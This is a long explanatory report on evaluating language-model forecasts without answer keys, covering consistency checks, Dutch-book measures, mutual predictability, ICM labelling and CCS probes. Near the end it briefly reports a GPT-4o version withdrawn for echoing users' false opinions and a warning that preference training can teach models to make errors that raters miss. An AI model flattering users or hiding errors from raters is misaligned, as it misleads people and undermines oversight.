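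A better design would have the predictor give one probability for a dated yes-or-no event. ForecastBench already does something similar by having its test models forecast the same questions with and without the market price. The price, which stands in for the model's answer, improved forecasts in 29 of 30 runs. This suggests that the failure came from what the project's predictors had to predict, and the general idea may still work.

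The predictor can also be a human forecaster who uses the model's answers. Hindustan Times quotes Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, who treats the company's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. His account doesn't show how much the AI improves them, because nobody knows what he would have predicted without it. To measure the improvement, an evaluator could randomly choose which questions come with the model's answer and supply a weaker model's answer of similar length for the others. Without the weaker model's answers for comparison, any improvement might come only from forecasters spending longer thinking about the question.

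## Checking that answers to related questions fit together

An evaluator can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent without waiting to see how its forecasts turn out. Suppose a model gives a company a 40% chance of going bankrupt by 2028 and a 30% chance by 2030. The two numbers cannot both be right, because any company that goes bankrupt by 2028 has also done so by 2030.

### Writing the linked questions

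Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They built on 2023 work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers even to simple forecasting questions and their negations. The procedure in the 2024 paper has four steps.

1. Collect base questions, each with a date and exact conditions for counting as "yes".
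2. Have a language model combine them into linked sets. From questions A and B it might write "A and B", "A or B" and "B, if A happens".
3. Ask the model under test each question separately.
4. Measure how far the probabilities are from satisfying the rule that links them.

Paleka and colleagues used ten rules. P(A) stands for the probability the model gives to A.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
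| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
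| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A if not B) |

For example, if a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing, and an 80% chance of being struck down in court if it passes, the conditional rule requires the model to give a 40% chance that the bill passes and is struck down.

The second step needs the most care. Random pairs of questions often make strange combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a language model rate the relevance of 2,000 candidate combinations, and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. They also had a model reject sets of questions with faulty logic, such as a "negation" that did not exactly reverse the original question's conditions.

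If the logic of a consistency check is faulty, an evaluator may mistake sensible answers for inconsistent ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, wrote ten pairs of questions in which both questions were supposed to mean the same thing. In one pair, the questions were whether US courts would block restrictions on postal ballots and whether the courts would strike them down. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking is more likely. Qwen2.5-32B gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which is reasonable, but Filbry and colleagues list this as a violation. In another pair, they treat a share price closing below $100 as equivalent to it dipping below $100 at least once, although a price can dip and recover within a day.

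### Dutch books

The ten rules concern different quantities, so their violations are hard to compare, but betting provides a common unit. A **Dutch book** is a set of bets at a forecaster's own stated odds that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone assigns a 51% probability to both a claim and its negation. That person should be willing to pay $0.51 for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another $0.51 for one that pays $1 if it is false. Together the contracts cost $1.02 and pay back $1.

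Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. Coherent probabilities rule out a Dutch book because every bet at those odds has an expected profit of zero. Any combination of the bets does too, so it cannot make money in every outcome.

To prove the other direction, we can write each possible outcome as a list with a one for each true claim and a zero for each false claim. The coherent sets of probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. An incoherent set lies outside the shape that these averages form, so a flat surface can separate it from every outcome. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives the bettor's stakes.

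Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. They compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

profit = max over *b* of [ min over outcomes of Σ *bᵢ*(*oᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ], where Σ|*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability of claim *i*, *oᵢ* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *bᵢ* is the stake, which is negative for a bet against the claim. Total stakes must be limited because a bettor with a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling every bet. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best stakes.

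Their worked example uses *z*, a stock's next-day return divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can therefore buy a $1 contract on each of the two narrow ranges and sell one on the wide range.

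| | Cash now | Later, if *z* is between −1 and 0 | Later, if *z* is between 0 and 1 | Later, if *z* is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "−1 to 0" | −$0.4000 | +$1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy "0 to 1" | −$0.3833 | 0 | +$1 | 0 |
| Sell "−1 to 1" | +$0.8167 | −$1 | −$1 | 0 |
| Total | +$0.0334 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does. The stakes total $3, so the profit is 0.0111 per dollar staked. This is also the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the model coherent. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes the sum correct, and any correction must change at least one of the three by at least that much.

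De Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if a bettor can't guarantee a profit from a model's answers, no other test of those answers could find incoherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, considers this the main advantage over checking selected rules, which can miss problems. Suppose a model gives three candidates a 50% chance each of winning an election that only one can win. Any two of these probabilities add up to 100%, so a check on pairs finds nothing wrong. But a bettor who sells the model a $1 contract on each candidate at these probabilities collects $1.50 and pays out at most $1, which guarantees a profit of at least $0.50.

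The full test takes much more computation as the number of claims grows, because the evaluator must list every possible combination of outcomes. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than a million combinations. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on large sets. Evaluators can use the full test on small families of closely related claims and apply separate rules to wide-ranging questions.

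### Why incoherence costs accuracy

Incoherence makes a language model less accurate, so it matters even though models don't usually make bets that a Dutch book could exploit. Suppose a model gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation. If the claim is true, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If it is false, the errors swap and the total is the same. A model that gives 50% to both has a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so the evaluator can tell that it is more accurate on this pair without knowing whether the claim is true.

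More generally, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + *e*, subtracting *e*/2 from each lowers the total squared error by *e*²/2, whether the claim is true or false. In the example, *e* is 0.2, so the error falls by 0.02.

The same holds for any incoherent set of probabilities. Dragonevskiy gives a short geometric proof, which extends an earlier one. It starts from the coherent set nearest to the model's probabilities. Because the coherent sets form a shape without dents, the lines from this nearest set to the model's probabilities and to any possible outcome meet at a right angle or wider. Every outcome is therefore closer to the nearest coherent set than to the model's probabilities, and moving to that set reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved.

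Because the added error grows with the square of the violation, small violations add very little. In the stock example, moving the three probabilities by 0.0111 each lowers their total squared error by only about 0.0004. The guarantee also applies only to the right correction. A model that gives 60% to both a claim and its negation could make them coherent by changing them to 90% and 10%, which gives a total squared error of 0.02 if the claim is true but 1.62 if it is false.

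The philosopher James Joyce used a result of this kind in 1998 to defend the laws of probability without relying on bets. The result depends on how inaccuracy is measured, and his critics could ask why anyone should measure it in the way the argument requires. If inaccuracy were the plain distance between probability and outcome, giving 60% to both a claim and its negation would produce a total error of 1.0 whichever was true. Giving 50% to both would produce the same total, so incoherence would not increase the error. But plain distance is a poor measure anyway, because it rewards a forecaster for exaggerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, such arguments now most commonly assume strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score.

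### Coherent forecasters who know nothing

Incoherence always reduces accuracy, but a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are coherent on any set of questions because their probabilities describe one possible world, but they are terrible.

Dragonevskiy found that 7-billion-parameter models with near-zero incoherence also had near-maximal confidence on most questions, and concluded that part of their apparent coherence does not reflect calibration.

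A forecaster who answers 50% to every question takes no position on any of them, but can do almost as well on the checks. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the rules in the table, it also passes "consequence", "and", "or" and "and-or", for seven of the ten. It fails the "but" check, because 0.5 does not equal 0.5 + 0.5, and both conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

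Coherence at one time also doesn't limit how beliefs change. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with pointing this out in 1967. A model could give rain a 20% chance and no rain an 80% chance, read a recipe for soup, and then change these to 90% and 10%. Its probabilities would be coherent both before and after the change.

An evaluator should therefore look at how a model's probabilities are spread before crediting it for coherence. If nearly all of them are close to 50%, or nearly all are close to 0% or 100%, a good result is weak evidence that the model understands the subject.

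### Whether consistent models forecast better

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes from mid-2024. The forecasters were eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason first. The researchers compared the forecasters' Brier scores with the size of their consistency violations. The paper dates from December 2024, so these models are now dated.

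Their measure of violation is also a bettor's guaranteed profit, but the odds move as the bettor trades. Suppose a model gives 70% to one wording of a claim and 40% to another. The bettor trades until both prices reach some new value, and earns the natural logarithm of the new probability of what happened divided by the old one. Moving both prices to 55.5% gives

- ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = 0.095 if the claim is true, and
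- ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) = 0.095 if it is false.

No other price guarantees more, so the violation is 0.095. For a claim and its negation, the same method gives

violation = −2 ln( √(*s*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *s*)*n*) ),

where *s* and *n* are the two stated probabilities.

This measure counts errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. If a model gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%, the total is ten percentage points away from 100% and the violation is 0.010. Probabilities of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but the violation is 0.057. That seems right, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal to anyone insuring against a disaster. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as failing a check if the violation is at least 0.01.

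The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The second column follows from the rules, except for the three checks that Paleka and colleagues mention.

| Check | Always saying 50% | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
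| Conditional | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

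The negation check is a poor guide to accuracy, though it is the simplest to write and the one people think of first. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to have worse Brier scores. The conditional check was a much better guide to accuracy on both sets of questions.

This is probably because a model can pass the negation check by staying near 50%, whereas the conditional check requires some idea of how two events are related. On the news questions, the three checks with the highest correlations are the three that a model that always answered 50% would fail. The pattern is weaker on the platform questions, where the "but" check did badly.

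These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and stronger models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. The correlations also depend on the measure of violation. Paleka and colleagues tried a second measure, which treats the forecaster as if it had estimated its probabilities by sampling, and counts how many standard deviations its answers are from a consistent set. With that measure, the correlation for expected evidence on platform questions was 0.77 instead of 0.20. An evaluator who wants a consistency score to stand in for accuracy should use several kinds of check, including conditional ones, and more than one measure of violation.

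Such a score would be most useful for distant events. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so anyone can run them on a model now and compare the results with its accuracy later.

### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ran the full Dutch book test on 15 models, many of them recent, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 100 stock-days, each a stock paired with a date in the second half of 2025. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in some range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a new session.

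The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Ranking the models by coherence and by accuracy gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Coherence also distinguished the models more reliably than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than chance would explain, while only 32 differed that clearly in accuracy. Luck accounts for most of a stock's movement on a given day, which probably keeps the Brier scores close together. Several of the models may have been trained on data that includes the returns they had to predict. That could improve their Brier scores but does not undermine the coherence test, which doesn't use the outcomes.

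The accuracy argument explains some of the agreement between the rankings, but perhaps not much of it. A profit of 0.199 means that any coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's by at least that much on some event. Repairing the incoherence would therefore lower the total squared error by at least 0.199², or about 0.04. This would improve the Brier score, which averages the error over 14 questions, by at least about 0.003, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models.

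Random variation between answers explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same probability in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs reduced its incoherence only modestly. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

### Prompt wording and richer sets of questions

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model in the main test, but when Andrews and Sarkar added notes to its prompt that should not affect a forecast, some made it about ten times more incoherent. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt "really optimistic" and one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%. Even "I had coffee this morning" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a statistically significant effect.

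Relevant information did not always help either. Adding a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model more coherent. Telling it to do the count itself and then apply judgement made it much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. A headline might still improve accuracy, so an evaluator should not choose a prompt on coherence alone.

These results come from one model and one kind of question, but they still mean that a comparison of models is valid only for the prompt used. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether a different prompt would change the ranking of the 15 models.

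Dragonevskiy offers a partial explanation for why wording matters. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from authors who assert a claim, half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will treat the style of a question as a clue to which group is writing. It might give the claim 70% when asked in the first group's style and 30% when asked in the second's. A bettor can then buy a bet on the claim at 30 cents and sell it at 70 cents, keeping 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. On this account, more training text would not solve the problem, because the model is already doing what its training rewards. The example is simplified, and it cannot explain incoherent answers to questions in the same style.

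Incoherence also grows when the questions have more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, first separately and then jointly, such as whether both would fall sharply. Including the joint questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Part of any such increase comes from the measure itself, because extra questions can only add betting opportunities. They therefore also compared sets of equal size, which in the two-stock version had four questions about one stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the joint questions covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to a known total. In the "dispersed" sets, they did not. The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison over two days.

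An evaluator should therefore compare profits only between models that answered the same questions. A low score on a few loosely related questions is also weak evidence that a model would stay coherent on a harder set.

### Separate chats or a shared one

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5-32B for coherence on political, economic and technological questions adapted from ForecastBench. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules (negation, paraphrase and consequence).

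When each question had its own chat, the models violated almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas region by the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it.

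When all the questions in a scenario shared one chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but do not rely on one stable set of beliefs across chats. Similarly, Andrews and Sarkar reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost to zero by putting all 14 stock questions in one prompt. But in the negation test by Li, He and Li, the commercial model Jev was equally incoherent whether the questions were asked together or separately.

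The violation rates probably exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, however small, reasoning that a bettor can scale up any sure profit by raising the stakes. Answers of 50% and 51% to a claim and its negation therefore count the same as 35% and 88%. They also used a sampling setting that lets answers vary from run to run, and they don't report how many violations this variation alone would produce. The consequence scenarios are especially sensitive to it, because each has six thresholds and a single pair in the wrong order counts as a violation. The drop in a shared chat is still informative, because the same strict standard applies to both arrangements.

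Asking related questions in separate chats is a more relevant test of whether a model seeks truth than asking them in one chat, where the model can calculate the next answer from its earlier one.

### Whether coherence makes truth likelier

Philosophers have long debated whether the coherence of a set of claims is a reason to believe them. They usually mean more by "coherence" than obeying the laws of probability. They consider claims more coherent the more the claims support one another, as the statements of several witnesses might.

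Agreement can be strong evidence when the sources judge independently and are right more often than chance. Suppose two witnesses are each right 70% of the time about yes-or-no questions, and a claim starts at 50%. If they judge independently and both say "yes", the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If the second witness just repeats the first, it rises only to 70%. If both are guessing, it stays at 50% even when they agree.

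Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson proved that, under their assumptions, no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the witnesses making the claims are independent and partly reliable. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, includes a section on such impossibility results.

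In an invented example of the problem, two sets of three claims, X and Y, each have a 20% chance of being entirely true before anyone testifies. The sets differ in how their claims tend to be false together.

| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 80% |
| All three false | 60% | 0% |
| Chance that all are true after reliable witnesses affirm them | 91% | 96% |
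| Chance that all are true after unreliable witnesses affirm them | 44% | 41% |

In both sets, a separate witness affirms each claim. The reliable witnesses affirm a false claim one tenth as often as a true one, and the unreliable witnesses 60% as often. If *x* is that ratio and *a*₀ to *a*₃ are the first four numbers in a column, the chance that all three claims are true is

*a*₀/(*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³).

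Set Y is more likely to be true than set X if the witnesses are reliable, and less likely if they are not. A measure of coherence based only on how the claims are related ranks X and Y the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Consistency checks are still useful despite these proofs. A violation of the laws of probability shows that at least one number should change, and the correlations in current models are an empirical matter that no proof can rule out. But the proofs limit how much an evaluator can infer from answers that support one another. All of a model's answers come from one network trained on one body of text, so they resemble the statements of witnesses who have discussed the case beforehand. If the text contains a systematic error, the answers may agree because they share it.

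## Measuring how well a model's answers predict one another

Most of a model's opinions have no known logical link to one another, so the laws of probability cannot show whether they fit together. For example, whether wet hair causes colds has no bearing on whether sugar makes children hyperactive. But knowing that a model accepts one of these popular beliefs helps predict whether it accepts the other.

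**Mutual predictability** is how well a judge model can predict a model's answer to one question from the model's answers to other questions. An evaluator can compute it without an answer key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a way to produce training labels without human help, and others have since used it to evaluate models.

### Four answers, one of which does not fit

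The judge reads all but one of the questions with their answers, as worked examples, and then assigns a probability to each possible answer to the remaining question. The evaluator does this for every question in turn and adds up the logarithms:

mutual predictability = Σ ln P(answer *i* | question *i*, all the other questions and answers).

The sum is zero if the judge predicts every answer with certainty, and it becomes more negative the more the answers surprise the judge.

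In this invented example, three models assess four claims about health. Each cell shows the model's answer and the probability the judge gave that answer.

| Claim | Accepts one myth | Rejects all four myths | Accepts all four myths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | False, 0.7 | False, 0.9 | True, 0.8 |
| Reading in dim light does not damage the eyes | True, 0.7 | True, 0.9 | False, 0.8 |
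| Going out with wet hair causes colds | False, 0.7 | False, 0.9 | True, 0.8 |
| Sugar does not make children hyperactive | False, 0.1 | True, 0.9 | False, 0.8 |
| Mutual predictability | −3.37 | −0.42 | −0.89 |

The first model's answer about sugar does not fit its other three answers. The judge gives it a probability of only 0.1, and also gives the other three lower probabilities when it is among the examples. Changing that answer raises the score from −3.37 to −0.42. But the third model also scores much better than the first, even though it is wrong about every claim and the first is right about three of the four.

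The second and third models are equally consistent, and only the judge's leanings separate them. An illustration by Wen and colleagues also depends on such leanings. It uses four statements about whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a program's tests. The labels that favour honesty and correct code score higher than the reverse because the judge already assigns them a higher probability. A judge trained on church texts in 1543 would have leaned towards the wrong answers about astronomy.

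### Searching for the most predictable labels

Wen and colleagues begin with claims that have no labels. They search for the set of labels that a **base model**, one trained only to predict text, finds most predictable. On its own, this search can end by giving every claim the same label, which is easy to predict and useless. They therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions:

score = *α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictory pairs,

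where *α* is a weight between 20 and 50. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

Even 100 claims have more than 10³⁰ possible sets of labels, so the search, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works in small steps.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, new or already labelled, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the other labels.
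3. If this creates a contradiction, replace the conflicting labels with the consistent pair that scores highest.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and declines as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search recover from a poor start. With the published settings, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at first and about 2% after 1,000 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

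Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 base models on the labels and tested them on new examples. The table compares their results with those of models trained on labels from benchmarks or people, or on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Judge solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
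| Pick the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Pick the blog post written by a man | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

In the third row, the human labels came from individual crowd workers. Models far outperform people on the fourth task. Five human annotators averaged 60% on it, so training on their labels would have limited the model's performance.

Wen and colleagues also corrupted correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels. Models given these labels did worse than models given the ICM labels. The mistakes in the ICM labels therefore seem to fit the model's own concept of the task, which makes them easier to learn from but harder to notice.

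It is less clear which part of the score produces these results. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability. When they removed the contradiction penalty, performance on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on the helpfulness task the search almost always gave every example the same label. In the LessWrong discussion *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who had replicated the work thought consistency was a much larger factor.

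ICM fails when the model does not associate the intended concept with the question. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

The TruthfulQA result also calls for some caution, because surface features of the answers may reveal which are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) audits the benchmark for such features. If true answers differ from false ones in length, for example, a judge can predict the labels from one another without considering whether the claims are true.

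### From yes-or-no answers to free text

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends the measure to written replies. A fixed judge reads a model's replies to other questions and tries to predict its reply to a new one. The essay reports a "surprisingly strong correlation" between how well the judge predicts a model's replies and the model's LMArena rating. Traits of the questions and the length and style of the replies did not explain the correlation.

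Of the models used as judges, base models gave scores that agreed most closely with the ratings. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning came second, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants, came last. Larger judges did better than smaller ones among base models but worse among the other two kinds.

The essay explains the ranking of judges by arguing that initial training and reasoning training both aim at truth, while instruction tuning aims at what people prefer. On this view, a larger instruction-tuned judge uses some of its extra capacity to store irrelevant features such as style. A simpler explanation is that the judge has to predict text from earlier text, which is what base models learn to do. Instruction tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, and it also made models less calibrated on exam questions. The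 ranking is therefore weak evidence that base models are closer to the truth.

Free text also gives a model more ways to be predictable without having consistent beliefs. A model that opens every reply with the same caveats or often repeats the same words will be easy to predict. An evaluator can check for this, as with uplift, by reversing a reply's claims while keeping most of its words.

### What a preference rating can validate

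Mutual predictability is measured without labels. Its correlation with LMArena ratings can still show that it tracks general ability, even though LMArena voters may prefer a reply that is not true.

But when a set of models runs from weak to strong, almost anything that improves with ability, including exam scores and grammar, will correlate with the ratings. The correlation therefore can't show that predictability measures truth in particular. Voters also can't reward a model for avoiding errors they don't notice. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) warned that training models to write text that people rate highly may teach them to make such errors. Voters may also favor models that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that critics said echoed users' opinions even when those opinions were false (*Reasoning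 Isn't Enough*, 2025).

A stronger validation would test a single model on questions with known correct answers, and check whether the answers that can't be predicted from its other answers are more often wrong. Using one model would prevent differences in ability between models from affecting the result.

### A false outlook can be just as predictable

Suppose a chatbot in 1543 follows the Church on every question except whether the Earth moves. Astronomical evidence has persuaded it that the Earth does. A judge that has read its other answers will expect it to reject heliocentrism. The chatbot loses points for the one answer it reached independently, and would score higher if it deferred to the Church on that question too. A flat-earther or a follower of a strict ideology can also be highly predictable.

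Researchers have had a similar argument about reading knowledge from inside a network. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's internal activity without labels. For each yes-or-no question, they append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the network's activity on both. They adjust for the difference that the words "Yes" and "No" make by themselves. The probe then converts the activity into two probabilities, *p* that the "Yes" version is true and *n* that the "No" version is true, and training minimises the average of

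(*p* − (1 − *n*))² + (the smaller of *p* and *n*)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second keeps the probe from answering 50% to everything.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. They argued that CCS works because few features other than truth satisfy the consistency rule.

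Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this objective. For example, a probe could report *p* = 1 and *n* = 0 for questions that contain the letter z, and *p* = 0 and *n* = 1 for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, which is the best possible result, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see what training does find.

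In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In the second, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the third, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted her answers about companies while classifying other topics well.

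Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find the most prominent feature, which may or may not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the adjustment for "Yes" and "No", which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions but does not ensure that the next most prominent difference is truth. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion may instead have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

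Their broader argument applies to mutual predictability. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so a method that looks for consistency may find one of them instead of the model's own beliefs.

Wen and colleagues see mutual predictability as an answer to this problem, because it requires much more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Labels found with it were 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, against 63.0% for CCS. A labelling unrelated to the text would also score badly, since no judge could predict it. But a labelling that marks prompts ending in "Banana" as "true" could still score well, because a judge could easily learn that rule from examples. A labelling that follows a political outlook would give the judge even more patterns to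 learn.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too easy. They built three kinds of dataset, in which some feature was more prominent than truth, the labels were unbalanced, or some questions had no well-defined answer. None of the standard techniques they tried did reliably well on any of the three, and combining techniques only partly helped.

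These conditions are common where evaluators most want a measure that needs no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements because ground truth for them is hard to construct. Moral judgements may predict one another because they are correct, or because they belong to a tradition that was common in the training text. An evaluator can use a low score to find answers worth examining, but a high score does not show which outlook the model has adopted.

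### Polling samples and models

An evaluator can also look for agreement on a single question by asking one model many times, or asking several models, and taking the most common answer. Voting this way among one model's answers typically raises accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 20%, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026).

Voting works well when errors are independent. If 25 independent voters are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Voting helps less with samples from one model, because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time on six questions and 30% of the time on another four. A single answer is right 60% of the time on average. The majority of 25 answers is right only about 61% of the time, because it is nearly always right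 on the first six questions and nearly always wrong on the other four.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds that polling usually does not make answers more truthful. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), apparently an earlier version, describes the experiment. The researchers gave yes-or-no and true-or-false questions to five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 on common sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. They sampled each model 25 times per question at each of two temperatures, and also pooled all five models for 125 votes.

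The table shows the accuracy of a single answer, followed by that of the majority of 25, at the higher temperature.

| Model | BoolQ | Future events | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 52.6% → 53.8% | 27.3% → 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% → 79.9% | 50.1% → 49.3% | 10.1% → 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% → 80.0% | 49.3% → 45.4% | 11.7% → 8.7% |
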